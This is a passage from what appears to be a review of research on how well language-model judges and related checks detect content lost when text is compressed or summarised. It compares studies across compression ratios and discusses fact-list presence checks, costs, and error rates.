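None of these experiments tests whether a judge can tell if an argument's conclusion still follows after a premise or step is removed. Fu and colleagues say that their benchmark does not cover omitted reasoning steps. A missing step might be easier to detect than a missing fact, because the judge can check whether each line follows from the one before. But a capable model might also supply the step itself and not notice that it is missing from the text.

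### Graded damage

These experiments mostly compare an intact text with a single damaged version. In *LLM as a Meta-Judge*, Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026) instead had models damage texts at six levels, from a harmless paraphrase at level 0 to severe invention at level 5. A good quality measure should give lower scores as the level rises. They tested automatic measures rather than language-model judges. These measures included BLEU, which counts shared word sequences, and BERTScore, the similarity measure that DaMoC uses to accept compressed text.

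They mainly asked whether planted damage can replace human judgments in choosing between such measures. They ranked the measures once by how well their scores tracked the damage levels and once by how well they tracked people's ratings, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. For answers to questions in Czech, the correlation reached 0.96 with Qwen 3 30B doing the damage. For news summaries, it ranged from 0.83 with Qwen 3 30B to 0.04 with Llama 3.3 70B, when both models had examples to follow.

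The result for summaries suggests a general problem with planted errors. The human ratings in that dataset partly measure completeness, because they depend on how many separate pieces of content a summary includes. A model told to make a text worse may mainly invent or alter content, so a measure that detects the damage could still be poor at detecting omissions. Fox and colleagues avoided this problem by verifying each removal separately.

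Eigler and colleagues' results also cast some doubt on DaMoC's acceptance check, because they suggest that a high similarity score is weak evidence that a text has kept its meaning. On the Czech questions and their English translations, the correlation between BERTScore and the absence of damage ranged from −0.07 to 0.48, depending on the version of BERTScore and the model that damaged the answers. These answers were short, and DaMoC compresses longer ones by deletion, so the figures may not apply to it.

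## Experiments that vary the degree of compression

Removing a known fact or condition tests whether a judge detects that loss, but not whether its grading becomes more or less reliable as text gets shorter. A developer choosing between 2:1 and 6:1 compression needs to know both. Five studies vary the degree of compression in some way. In three, a model assesses the shortened text, and in the other two, researchers measure how many questions models can still answer from it.

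When grading compressed text, a judge can wrongly reject terse text that has kept its content, such as version B of the pump rule, or wrongly pass fluent text that has lost its content, such as version A. Deeper compression could plausibly increase both errors, because it tends to make text terser and remove more content.

### Ten tasks, with and without the source

Robertson and Koyejo ran their "same source?" test alongside an ordinary quality judge on ten datasets. They describe each dataset by its ratio of input length to output length, which ranges from 1.1:1 for translation to 20.2:1 for peer reviews of scientific papers.

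GPT-4o-mini wrote about 30 versions of each source under different instructions. Some instructions were to write an accurate text, or to present the same content in another style, such as academic or poetic. The researchers call the resulting texts good-faith versions. Other instructions were to distort the source, for example by changing facts or leaving out controversial parts, or to make little effort.

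GPT-4o-mini also served as the judge. It compared the versions in pairs and chose the better one, given either the source or only a short description of the task. The table gives Cohen's d, the gap between the average scores of good-faith and degraded versions, measured in standard deviations. A negative number means the judge scored the degraded versions higher on average.

| Task and dataset | Ratio | Judge with source | Judge without source | "Same source?" test |
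|---|---|---|---|---|
| news translation (WMT14) | 1.1:1 | 2.53 | 0.24 | 3.32 |
| literary translation (Opus Books) | 1.3:1 | 3.50 | −0.62 | 3.08 |
| summaries of chats (SamSum) | 4.8:1 | 2.70 | 0.54 | 6.14 |
| summaries of medical papers (PubMed) | 6.7:1 | 8.14 | 3.25 | 6.53 |
| summaries of several news stories (Multi-News) | 9.0:1 | 4.06 | 0.54 | 6.55 |
| summaries of American bills (BillSum) | 9.3:1 | 4.23 | 0.16 | 5.91 |
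| news summaries (CNN/Daily Mail) | 13.8:1 | 3.55 | 0.72 | 5.87 |
| summaries of Reddit stories (Reddit TIFU) | 16.1:1 | 2.70 | 0.05 | 7.23 |
| very short news summaries (XSum) | 18.5:1 | 3.39 | −0.28 | 6.69 |
| peer reviews (ICLR) | 20.2:1 | 0.26 | −1.69 | 1.82 |

The clearest result is that giving the judge the source improved its performance on all ten datasets. The researchers had set 0.5 as the threshold for a useful effect. The judge passed that threshold on nine datasets with the source and on only four without it, although Robertson and Koyejo give the second number as six in their text.

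The source-blind judge preferred degraded text at the two highest ratios and at 1.3:1, where almost nothing had been compressed, but it did well at 6.7:1. Deep compression alone does not seem to explain its failures. The judge with the source also had its best result on the medical papers, so the degraded summaries in that dataset may have been easy to recognise.

### Why the ratios don't form a depth curve

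The two lowest compression ratios come from translation and the highest comes from peer review, which is closer to criticism than to compression. A curve that rises and then falls, peaking at about 11:1, fitted the "same source?" results much better than a straight line, although Robertson and Koyejo had predicted that detection would fall steadily as the ratio rose. But the curve may only reflect differences between the three kinds of task, since the seven summarisation datasets show no such pattern by themselves.

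Results on those seven datasets hint that the source-blind judge gets worse as compression deepens. The rank correlation between compression ratio and effect size is −0.68 for that judge and −0.27 for the judge with the source. With only seven datasets, either figure could easily be due to chance, and the datasets also differ in subject and style.

Another problem is that the ratios come from the datasets' own reference summaries, while the judge read longer ones written by GPT-4o-mini. On CNN/Daily Mail, the articles averaged 619 words and the faithful summaries 106, so the true ratio was about 5.9:1 instead of 13.8:1. All the summaries had the same 150-token limit, so the reported ratios probably overstate the compression in the other high-ratio datasets too.

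The good-faith label is also loose, because it depends on the instructions rather than on what each version actually preserved. In translation, the good-faith group includes poems, comic versions and a version in the style of the year 2200, while the low-effort group includes a translation in words a child could understand. A judge that can't see the German original might reasonably prefer the simple translation to the poem, so the −0.62 for literary translation may partly measure taste.

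The results also depend on the judge. When Robertson and Koyejo repeated the literary translation test with Llama 3.3 70B on 30 passages, the source-blind result changed from −0.62 to 0.41, though the margin of error was almost as large as the new result. On the medical papers, Llama scored 4.81 without the source, compared with 3.25 for GPT-4o-mini. The negative results therefore may not apply to stronger judges.

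Even when the effect sizes are large, the scores seem less reliable for individual texts. The effect sizes compare averages over many versions, which hides much of the variation that a filter would face. Robertson and Koyejo also tested whether the scores could distinguish a pair of faithful versions from a pair in which one was degraded. On XSum, the judge with the source had an effect size of 3.39 but an AUC of only 0.645. On the peer reviews, its AUC was 0.483, no better than chance. The "same source?" test did somewhat better, with AUCs of 0.767 on XSum and 0.544 on the peer reviews.

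### What the source-blind judge let through

The results for particular kinds of summary show more directly what the judge missed. These are the shares of comparisons that different versions won on CNN/Daily Mail:

| Version | Judge with source | Judge without source |
|---|---|---|
| faithful | 0.876 | 0.832 |
| hints of a conspiracy added | 0.703 | 0.777 |
| facts subtly changed | 0.324 | 0.672 |
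| low effort | 0.355 | 0.370 |
| human-written reference | 0.234 | 0.117 |

The versions with changed facts show the value of the source most clearly, because their score more than doubled when the judge couldn't check them against it. The low-effort versions scored poorly either way, probably because a reader can tell that a summary is vague without seeing the article.

This is good evidence that a judge can pass fluent but damaged text, but weaker evidence about omissions. Some instructions were to omit information, such as by removing context or selecting only the facts that supported one story. Robertson and Koyejo pool these versions with inventions and distortions in their effect sizes, so judges could detect omissions much less often than the overall results suggest.

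The judge may have made the opposite error when it gave the human summaries low scores. These summaries averaged 43 words, less than half the length of the faithful machine summaries, and the judge rarely chose them even though it was prompted to ignore length. But the longer summaries may have contained more of the article, in which case preferring them was reasonable. A fair test of bias against terse text would need a short version that kept all the content of the long one.

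The "same source?" test is weak at detecting small changes. Versions of the peer reviews with altered experimental results scored 0.893 on it, and faithful versions scored 0.901. A review can get a result wrong and still share nearly all its details with other reviews of the same paper. The quality judge that was given the source separated the two better, scoring altered versions 0.565 and faithful versions 0.698.

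### Deleting words by class

A cleaner way to vary the degree of compression is to shorten the same text in steps. *CAVEWOMAN* (Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt, 2026) uses a series of filters to do this, in order to study whether writing without grammar saves money on language models. A program labels each word with its part of speech, and each filter removes everything the previous one did and more.

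Applied by hand to the 37-word pump rule, the first three filters leave:

| Level | Words kept | Result | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all but articles, prepositions, conjunctions, particles, "to" and modal verbs | pump be restarted only pressure has fallen 2 bar, restart level rupture seal. exception is emergency pump, whose seal is rated 6 bar. | 1.6:1 |
| 2 | nouns, verbs, numbers | pump be restarted pressure has fallen 2 bar restart level rupture seal exception is emergency pump seal is rated 6 bar | 1.8:1 |
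| 3 | nouns, numbers | pump pressure 2 bar restart level seal exception emergency pump seal 6 bar | 2.8:1 |

A fourth filter keeps the first 15 words of the third result, so it changes nothing here.

Adeyemi and colleagues used an entailment model, a small model that decides whether one statement follows from another, to check whether two texts meant the same thing. The model accepted a pair only if each text followed from the other. Its task is similar to a prompted judge's, although it isn't one. To measure the model's errors, they ran it on 70 filter-built pairs at each level and assumed that the texts in each pair were equivalent. The model rejected 2.9% of the pairs at level 1, 28.6% at level 2 and 50.0% at level 3.

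These figures would be strong evidence that wrongful rejections increase with depth if the pairs were equivalent. Adeyemi and colleagues describe them as equivalent "by construction", but the filters make that doubtful. The filters use the standard Penn Treebank labels. The label for prepositions also covers "if", "because", "unless" and often "except", and the label for articles also covers "no", "some" and "every". The level 1 filter therefore turns "No pump may be restarted" into "pump be restarted".

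The pump rule loses its condition and its cause at the same level. "Only" survives, but it is unclear what it applies to, and "has fallen 2 bar" could mean that the pressure dropped by that amount. The exception is still recognisable because the manual happened to use a noun for it. Level 2 also removes the word "not", so "the seal is rated" and "the seal is not rated" both become "seal is rated".

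Some of the rejections that the researchers counted as errors may therefore have been correct. The low figure at level 1 is also hard to interpret, because Adeyemi and colleagues don't report how many of the 70 pairs contained a condition or a negation. If few did, the model was right to accept nearly all the pairs, but otherwise it may have accepted texts that had lost their logic.

Their main experiments give further reason to doubt the equivalence. They applied the same filters to questions before giving them to models. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, GPT-4o answered 89.8% of the original questions correctly, but 74.4%, 22.1% and 5.8% at the first three levels of filtering. The filters must have removed something useful, although the researchers also gave the models less room to answer at each level, which probably explains part of the decline.

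The pattern was different when models wrote the terse text themselves. Adeyemi and colleagues told models to answer in the style of each filter, then compared each answer with the same model's unrestricted one. For GPT-4o on GSM8K, the entailment model accepted 80.1%, 80.5% and 78.8% of answers at levels 1 to 3, so rejections hardly increased. A model that chooses its own words can keep the relations that a filter deletes, but the models may also have followed the strictest instructions only loosely.

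Acceptance was much lower on other tasks. Across six of the eight models and all five benchmarks, 51.9% of the level 1 answers were correct but failed the comparison with the unrestricted answer. Only 11.4% were correct but failed a separate check against the correct answer alone. The difference suggests that most of the rejections concerned the explanation. In one example, a model replaced several steps of reasoning with "Yes." The answer was correct, but the entailment model rightly rejected the pair because the reasoning was missing.

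Adeyemi and colleagues tried to rule out length as the explanation by cutting each unrestricted answer to the length of the terse one. The share of all level 1 answers that were correct but failed the comparison then rose to 80.4%. But cutting a step-by-step answer short removes its conclusion, which could break the equivalence by itself. The result therefore can't show how much the entailment model is biased against terse text.

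### Fragments and fluent reconstructions

In *Every Time I Hire a Linguist, Inference Costs Go Down*, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured what remains in compressed text by asking models questions about it. They started with 42 hand-written programs based on linguistic rules, such as keeping negations or deleting relative clauses. Language models then edited and combined these programs in a 30-round search. The search kept the programs whose output best supported question answering, and produced a separate compressor for each of four target ratios (1.5:1, 2.5:1, 4:1 and 6:1).

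Small models answered the questions in two tests. In the direct test, they read the compressed text. In the reconstruction test, they read another model's attempt to rebuild the original from the compressed text. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over three models and 200 questions per dataset.

| Source text | Test | 1.5:1 | 2.5:1 | 4:1 | 6:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
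| English exam passages (RACE) | direct | 86.0 | 69.5 | 66.0 | 59.5 |
| | reconstruction | 82.5 | 72.0 | 56.6 | 56.5 |
| research papers (Qasper) | direct | 62.5 | 54.0 | 46.5 | 39.5 |
| | reconstruction | 33.0 | 28.0 | 32.5 | 26.5 |
| several documents (Multi-doc QA) | direct | 62.5 | 57.0 | 51.0 | 43.0 |
| | reconstruction | 33.9 | 38.5 | 34.5 | 36.5 |
| chat histories (LongMemEval) | direct | 42.9 | 49.5 | 48.5 | 44.5 |
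| | reconstruction | 54.0 | 52.0 | 49.5 | 47.0 |

Direct accuracy fell as compression increased on three of the datasets. On the chat histories it rose before falling, perhaps because shortening a long, rambling source makes the relevant part easier to find. So more compression doesn't always make a text less useful, even when it removes more information.

Reconstruction can make the remaining information easier to use, which may explain the better results on chat histories at 1.5:1. But reconstruction nearly halved accuracy on research papers at the same ratio. The rebuilding model may have dropped or changed details, and its 4,096-token limit may have cut long papers short.

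The research papers suggest how a judge could make both errors at once. A reconstructed paper should read like ordinary prose. The compressed version is a set of fragments, but it supports nearly twice as many correct answers as the reconstruction. A judge that valued fluency would probably prefer the reconstruction, though this is a prediction, because Ma and colleagues didn't ask a judge to grade either version. Smoothing steps like the one in DaMoC carry the same risk.

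A judge, GPT-5.4-mini, marked the answers on three of the datasets. Its verdict matched the majority of three human annotators on 83 of 100 answers. That is accurate enough to detect large changes in what models can answer, but it doesn't show whether the judge could find content missing from a whole passage.

The search also found that the best kind of deletion depends on the compression ratio. The best program at 1.5:1 deletes individual words. At 4:1 it selects sentences and then removes words from them, and at 6:1 it selects sentences and removes whole phrases or clauses. The best programs up to 4:1 still have rules protecting negations and connectives, while the 6:1 program discards finer detail.

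This shift could make losses harder to see, because deleting a whole sentence may leave the surrounding sentences intact, while deleting words leaves broken phrases. If the missing sentence contained an exception, a source-blind judge might find the 6:1 text more natural than the 1.5:1 text but be less able to tell what was lost. A developer therefore can't tell from a single ratio which of the two errors to expect.

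### Fine details at greater depth

Arbuzov and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of compression depth, because they ran one deletion tool, LLMLingua-2, at two settings on the same passages. On their harder questions, which concern exact numbers, conditions, boundary cases and secondary details, GPT-4o-mini lost 11.8 percentage points of accuracy when the tool kept half of the tokens and 21 points when it kept a third.

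Adeyemi and colleagues saw an even larger effect when they used the same tool on short questions. When the tool kept half of the tokens, three models answered 20–35% of the GSM8K questions correctly. One of them, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, reached 66% when the tool kept 80%. On multiple-choice science questions, the tool at the 50% setting deleted the letters that labelled the options. The models couldn't give the required answer without those letters, and accuracy dropped to 6–7%.

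Telegraphic rewriting doesn't use fixed settings, but Arbuzov and colleagues could still compare passages that were shortened by different amounts. GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, answered 187 questions about main facts correctly from the original but wrongly from the rewrite. These rewrites kept 53.1% of the original tokens on average, compared with 58.5% for all passages. The difference is small but, given the number of failures, probably not due to chance. It doesn't prove that compression caused the failures, since some passages may have been both easier to shorten and harder to answer questions about.

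The losses occurred even though the rewriting model had the source text and instructions to check its work against a 12-point checklist, which includes preserving information and verifying numbers. Arbuzov and colleagues don't report results without the checklist, so it may have prevented other losses.

How much damage deletion appears to do also depends on which model reads the text. With half the tokens kept, GPT-4o lost only 6.3 points on the fine-detail questions, about half as much as GPT-4o-mini. A stronger model may be better at working out how fragments fit together, so a strong judge could correctly accept a terse text that a small model would struggle to learn from.

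### Judging relevance from summaries

*The Effect of Document Summarization on LLM-Based Relevance Judgments* (Mohtadi, Roitero and colleagues, 2025) found that shortening a text hardly changed the accuracy of one of two judges. GPT-4o wrote summaries of at most about 80 or 120 tokens. GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B then rated each document's relevance to a search query from either its summary or its full text. The researchers compared these ratings with those of human assessors who had read the full documents.

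The table gives weighted kappa, a version of kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones.

| Judge | Collection | 80-token summary | 120-token summary | Full document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | DL-19 | 0.583 | 0.574 | 0.582 |
| GPT-4o | DL-20 | 0.561 | 0.562 | 0.560 |
| GPT-4o | RAG-24 | 0.493 | 0.497 | 0.493 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | DL-19 | 0.362 | 0.350 | 0.335 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | DL-20 | 0.245 | 0.313 | 0.277 |
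| Llama 3.1 8B | RAG-24 | 0.165 | 0.247 | 0.198 |

GPT-4o's agreement with people barely changed with the degree of compression. Llama's varied more, but not in a consistent direction. On DL-20, Llama labelled 30.0% of documents irrelevant when it read the shorter summaries, 62.7% when it read the longer ones and 54.0% when it read the full text. People labelled 68.3% irrelevant. A developer using a small judge might therefore see scores change greatly for reasons that have little to do with how much content each text lost.

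The stable results for GPT-4o are weak evidence that a judge can handle compressed training text. Relevance depends mainly on a document's subject, and a summary can keep the subject while dropping conditions or exceptions. All three versions of the pump rule, including version C, would be relevant to a search for "when to restart a pump". Two of the collections also consist of short web passages, so an 80-token limit may have compressed many of them only slightly.

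Mohtadi and colleagues tested their summarising prompt on a separate set of news articles and had GPT-4o grade its own summaries. The summaries scored 4.74 out of 5 for fluency and 4.36 for relevance. None of the four criteria measured completeness, so even accurate grades would not show how much the summaries left out.

### Whether either error grows with depth

The evidence that judges pass damaged text is stronger than the evidence that they do so more often at higher compression ratios. Robertson and Koyejo show the error directly, and their summarisation results weakly suggest that it grows when the judge can't see the source. The theory also suggests this, because more sources can produce the same short text. A judge that can see the source might instead make more errors at lower ratios, since the models in Fu and colleagues' experiments did worse when fewer lines were missing.

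The evidence that judges wrongly reject terse text is less direct. Adeyemi and colleagues report a steep increase in rejections, but their figures mix wrongful rejections with correct ones. Zhu and colleagues' emoji-and-arrow texts establish the risk for extreme styles but don't show how it changes as ordinary prose gets shorter.

None of these five studies has a judge grade the same passages at several ratios with a verified record of what each version lost. Without that record, even a steady pass rate can be misleading. Suppose that a developer compresses 100 passages at two depths, with these invented results:

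| | 2:1 | 6:1 |
|---|---|---|
| Intact texts | 80 | 40 |
| Damaged texts | 20 | 60 |
| Intact texts that the judge rejects | 8 | 8 |
| Damaged texts that the judge passes | 10 | 48 |
| All texts that pass | 82 | 80 |
| Damaged share of the texts that pass | 12% | 60% |

Both errors become more common in this example. As compression increases from 2:1 to 6:1, the share of intact texts the judge rejects rises from 10% to 20%, and the share of damaged texts it passes rises from 50% to 80%. Yet the overall pass rate falls by only two percentage points, so the developer could easily conclude that the extra compression did almost no harm.

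## Checking a text against a list of what it should contain

When each verdict covers a whole text, the pass rate can hold steady while losses grow. A developer can instead list the points in the source and have the judge look for each one in the compressed text. This replaces one open question, whether anything is missing, with many closed ones, such as whether a medical note includes the patient's allergy to clindamycin. Each closed question, called a presence check, gives the judge something specific to look for.

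### From a source to a flag

The pipeline that Fox and colleagues built for medical notes works in five steps:

1. A model reads the transcript, but not the note, and lists the clinically important facts. In one test, it listed 39.2 facts per note on average.
2. A second model audits the list and removes facts that the transcript doesn't support or that duplicate others. This left 37.6.
3. The audit also grades how much it would matter if each fact were missing, using a written rubric.
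4. A judge looks for each fact in the note and marks it as fully present, partly present or absent. The pipeline then looks again for anything marked absent.
5. The pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

The pipeline flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and 2.7% of the intact ones. The best ordinary judge flagged 8.3% and 6.5%, respectively. Fox and colleagues chose the rule in step 5 after seeing the verdicts on some of these notes, which could have inflated the result, but on the remaining notes the pipeline flagged 27.8% of those with an omission.

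Much of the improvement comes from that rule. Averaging the verdicts into a coverage score works less well because one missing fact among 38 barely changes the average. On a smaller set of notes, the average coverage score was 0.953 for intact notes and 0.929 for damaged ones. At a false-alarm rate of 2.1%, a threshold on the average caught 7.6% of the damaged notes, while the rule caught 20.6% using the same verdicts.

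The second detector, the evolved prompt, is the winner of the first automatic prompt search, run with high reasoning. In a single call, the model lists the transcript's facts, checks the note for each one and returns a score out of 10. Any score below 10 counts as a flag.

| | Pipeline | Evolved prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Notes with a critical omission flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
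| Intact notes flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Paired discrimination on commissions | 0.661 | 0.978 |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What a flag contains | the missing fact and its severity | a score |

The evolved prompt's 36.9% catch rate comes from a majority vote over three runs, while its price appears to be for one call. Single runs caught slightly more, 38.6% to 41.0%, with false-alarm rates of 6.2% to 9.8%. The audit accounts for 71% of the pipeline's cost. If several notes share a transcript, the pipeline can reuse the list, which lowers the cost to about $0.14 per note. A developer who compresses each passage to several lengths could save money the same way.

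The pipeline is weak at catching invented content because a text can include an invented sentence and still contain everything on the list. Anyone using it would also need an ordinary faithfulness judge.

Both detectors fail when the note restates the removed fact elsewhere. The pipeline flagged none of the 57 such notes, and the evolved prompt flagged four, which is about the rate of its false alarms. *One note in three* (2026), a companion study of commercial products, concludes that finding omissions is still mainly a job for human reviewers.

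The test is also partly circular, because Fox and colleagues built the benchmark by listing facts from transcripts, which is how the pipeline works too. They reply that a cruder fact-checking recipe with its own prompts did about as well on paired discrimination. A physician sided with the pipeline on all ten notes where it disagreed with the best ordinary judge. He didn't know which system had given which verdict, but he was one of the researchers. The pipeline's advantage shrinks with a stronger judge. With a Gemini model and false alarms held at 2.1%, the pipeline caught 22.1% of damaged notes and an ordinary prompt caught 16.5%.

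### How much the list contributes

A list helps a little even if the judge gives only one overall score. Fox and colleagues put the pipeline's audited list into an ordinary judge's prompt, which raised paired discrimination on omissions from 0.570 to 0.634. A simpler version of the pipeline, which gives a separate verdict on each fact, reached 0.786 on the same notes. The list therefore accounts for about a third of the gain, and the separate verdicts for the rest. This split is approximate because the 0.634 comes from a single run and the two lists differed slightly.

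Small error rates add up when each fact is checked separately. If each of 38 checks had a 1% chance of wrongly marking a fact as absent, and the errors were independent, about 32% of texts that contain every fact would be marked as missing at least one. Real checks may be less accurate. In *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026), a second model repeated decisions about whether a hospital summary stated a given fact, and agreed with the first model on 89.5% of them.

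One reason to act only on critical facts is that a good note can leave out less important ones. When Fox and colleagues also counted middle-grade facts, the pipeline caught 59.0% of the damaged notes but flagged 35.7% of the intact ones. Some of the flagged intact notes did lack a fact on the list.

### Values and relations in the pump rule

What a presence check can find depends on what is in the list. For the pump rule, a list of values would contain the 2 bar threshold and the emergency seal's 6 bar rating. Version A passes both checks: "Restart the pump when pressure is below 2 bar. The emergency pump has a 6 bar seal." A list that also names the condition, the cause and the exception gives a different result:

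| Presence check | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the text give a threshold of 2 bar? | yes | yes | no |
| Does it rate the emergency pump's seal at 6 bar? | yes | yes | no |
| Does it forbid a restart unless the pressure is below 2 bar? | no | yes | no |
| Does it warn that a restart above the limit can rupture the seal? | no | yes | no |
| Does it exempt the emergency pump from the limit? | no | yes | no |

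Version A fails three checks, and the failures show what to restore. Version B passes every check despite its poor grammar, so this method should also help prevent judges from wrongly rejecting terse text.

Version A would probably pass the question "Does the text mention the pressure condition for a restart?" because it mentions both pressure and a restart. The question has to state what the condition rules out. The model that writes the list could also reduce a rule in the source to a threshold, and the check would then not test whether the text preserves the relation in the rule.

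An incomplete list may even be worse than no list. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether judges notice that a document is out of date. The judges had the relevant texts, and some also had a record of which documents had replaced which. When the record lacked the relevant entry, Gemini's catches fell from 22 of 24 to 4, GPT-5.5's from 24 to 10 and Claude's from 19 to 12. The record contained nothing false, but the judges apparently relied on it over the texts. A judge with a list of values might likewise stop checking for conditions.

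### Tests of lists that include conditions

Nobody seems to have tested a full list of relations, with conditions, causes, exceptions and inference steps as separate items, against copies of a text that have lost them. *KEEP-Bench* (Man, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, with 1,364 cases in which a compressed text must preserve a condition as well as the facts around it.

Each case has a question and about 21 paragraphs. Answering the question takes two to four facts. One of them holds only under a stated condition, and another paragraph makes clear that it may not hold otherwise. The condition can be the source of a claim as well as an "if" or an "unless". In one example, a region has 45,000 species of wildlife according to one survey, while other surveys give different numbers. The names are fictional, so a model can't fill in a missing fact from memory.

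GPT-5.2 checked whether each fact and condition could be recovered from the compressed text alone. It agreed with people on 91 of 100 sampled decisions in these cases, and on 93% across the whole benchmark. This is encouraging for relation lists, but the sample contained equal numbers of five kinds of verdict, so accuracy could differ on a natural mix.

The checks found many losses, even though the prompts asked the models to preserve conditions. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, kept the condition in 85.2% of cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 83.5% and GPT-5.4-mini in only 50.1%. Man and colleagues also varied the permitted length, and the table shows how often the condition and all the required facts survived. The ratios are approximate because the models' outputs differed in length.

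| Compressor | about 45:1 | about 25:1 | about 10:1 to 15:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 47.5% | 71.2% | 85.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.1% | 70.0% | 88.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 23.8% | 37.0% | 52.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 14.0% | 29.3% | 47.4% |

These results fill part of a gap in the earlier compression studies by recording what the same passages lost at several lengths. All four models lost more as they compressed the text further. But Man and colleagues did not have an ordinary judge grade the outputs, so the results can't show whether grades would have fallen too. The compression ratios are also much higher than in most training pipelines, and the models compressed each source for a known question, which a developer writing training text usually doesn't have.

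Better compressors may leave losses that are harder to find. Man and colleagues examined 991 cases from across the benchmark in which all four Gemma models had lost at least one required item. The smallest model lost exactly one item in 15.8% of these cases, and the largest did so in 61.0%. In Fox and colleagues' experiments, ordinary judges missed this kind of damage, a single gap in an otherwise complete text.

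*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) applies similar checks to the summaries that AI agents write to replace earlier parts of a long conversation. A model checked whether the summaries kept 269 constraints set by users, and labelled only three as contradicted. A judge looking only for contradictions would therefore have missed almost all of the dropped constraints.

Some checklists cover logic in general terms instead. One in *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) has the judge check whether a summary preserves "negations, conditions, qualifiers, and exceptions". That covers the right content, but the judge still has to find the conditions in the source on its own, so the question remains fairly open-ended. The same checklist's question about causes covers only causes that the summary asserts, and version A asserts none. Similarly, the questions in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge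 Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) cover whether a summary adds a causal link or makes a conditional statement sound definite, but not whether it drops a cause.

### Questions, entailment and coverage scores

Summarisation researchers have used lists for more than 20 years. The Pyramid Method of 2004 scored summaries by the small units of content they included. QuestEval, from 2021, generated questions and checked whether the summary answered them. In 2023, FActScore split generated text into atomic facts and checked whether each was true, and MED-OMIT listed facts to measure omissions from medical summaries. FineSurE, from 2024, scored faithfulness and coverage separately.

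An entailment check tests whether a text supports a claim, and what it can find depends on which text the claims come from. If they come from the compressed text and are checked against the source, the check finds inventions but not omissions, so version C of the pump rule would pass. Taking the claims from the source and checking them against the compressed text makes entailment a presence check.

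Checking whether a compressed text can answer a list of questions is more lenient than checking whether it conveys a list of facts. In *Preserving What Matters*, Fahimi, Pottanigari and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 list the facts and questions in each source, label each item as a main point or supporting detail, and check summaries against both lists. Preservation scores were always higher for questions than for facts, for example 0.75 compared with 0.50 for GPT-4.1-mini's summaries of contracts. Fahimi and colleagues explain that a summary gets credit for a question if it contains enough information to answer it, but for a fact only if it conveys that fact.

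A reader can also guess the right answer, as a model reading version A probably would if asked about a restart at 4 bar. Man and colleagues give a subtler example, in which a drama and a documentary share a title but have different settings. Gemma's compressed text kept both settings, so a reader could still find both answers, but it merged the two programmes into one with contradictory settings.

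Their own pilot suggests that question answering still catches many losses when guessing is hard. They used 200 questions about fictional people and places, each with two correct answers. GPT-5.2 gave both answers to 94.0% of the questions when it read the original text, 96.0% when it read compressed texts that had kept everything, and 11.5% when it read texts that had lost something. Real training text covers subjects that models already know, so guessing could hide more of the losses.

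*COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) checks a summary without a judge. It changes one fact in the source and measures the probability a language model assigns to the same summary before and after the change. If the pump manual's limit were changed to 3 bar, version A should become less likely, because it still gives the limit as 2 bar. If the manual were instead changed to apply the limit to the emergency pump too, version A should stay about as likely as before, which would suggest that it had lost the exception. On 80 matched pairs, the method reached an AUC of 0.764 to 0.825 with four open models. The published test covers single facts, so whether the method works on relations is still a guess. It also needs a list of things to change.

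### A million texts

The rates from Fox and colleagues give a rough idea of what these checks could do for a corpus. This example is an illustration, since it borrows rates from medical notes. Suppose that a million compressed texts include 100,000 damaged ones:

| | Pipeline | Evolved prompt | Best ordinary judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged texts flagged | 24,600 | 36,900 | 8,300 |
| Intact texts flagged | 24,300 | 55,800 | 58,500 |
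| Flags that are correct | 50% | 40% | 12% |
| Texts left after removing flagged ones | 951,100 | 907,300 | 933,200 |
| Damaged share of what is left | 7.9% | 7.0% | 9.8% |

Discarding texts at random would be right 10% of the time, so the ordinary judge is hardly worth running. The other two methods do better but still leave most of the damage in place. At the prices measured on medical notes, the pipeline would cost $450,000 and one pass of the evolved prompt $46,000. The pipeline may be more useful for checking a few thousand texts to see what a compression method tends to lose, because it identifies the missing content.

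The table's figures are less precise than they look, because the pipeline's false-alarm rate comes from three flags on 112 intact notes. The 95% interval for that rate is 0.9% to 7.6%, and within that range the share of correct flags could be from about 26% to 75%.

Real text could change the result even more. When Fox and colleagues ran the evolved prompt on notes from commercial products, it flagged 85.1% of those with a verified omission and 44.2% of those an earlier review had cleared. At those rates, a developer would discard 48% of the million texts, but only 2.9% of the rest would be damaged. A clinic would not accept that many false alarms, but a developer with plenty of text might. The cleared notes may have contained omissions that the earlier review missed, so the actual false-alarm rate could be lower.

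### Deciding what must survive

Compression leaves things out by design, so almost any good summary would fail a check against a list of everything in the source. The cruder method that Fox and colleagues tried checked about 62 unaudited facts per consultation and flagged 98.7% of the intact notes. Fahimi and colleagues found a related problem when models had to summarise groups of documents in 100 words. The judge's score for avoiding invented content fell by about 5 points out of 10, which they attribute to the judge mistaking omitted details for unsupported ones.

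Someone has to decide what is important before the checking starts, and models agree little on this without guidance. Two models that graded the same medical details without a written rubric had a kappa of 0.18. In a second run with a rubric, the kappa was 0.66. The rubric probably helped, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect, because the first run used two generations of one model family on 171 items and the second used models from two families on 683.

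People can also apply the rubric fairly consistently. An independent clinician used it to grade 12 findings from the companion study, matching the existing grade on nine and differing by one grade on the other three. The pipeline's own grades had weaker support. The physician among the researchers regraded ten facts that had triggered flags and at first called only one critical. After seeing more context, he called six critical and considered all ten clinically important.

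A poor definition of importance can reward the wrong text. Fahimi and colleagues' fact preservation score is

FPS = (M_s / M_c) × (1 − S_s / S_c),

where M_c and S_c are the numbers of main and supporting facts in the list, and M_s and S_s are the numbers that the summary keeps. The second factor penalises excessive detail. Suppose that the list for the pump rule has the condition and cause as main facts and the exception as the only supporting one. A text that keeps all three scores 1 × (1 − 1) = 0, and a text that drops the exception scores 1.

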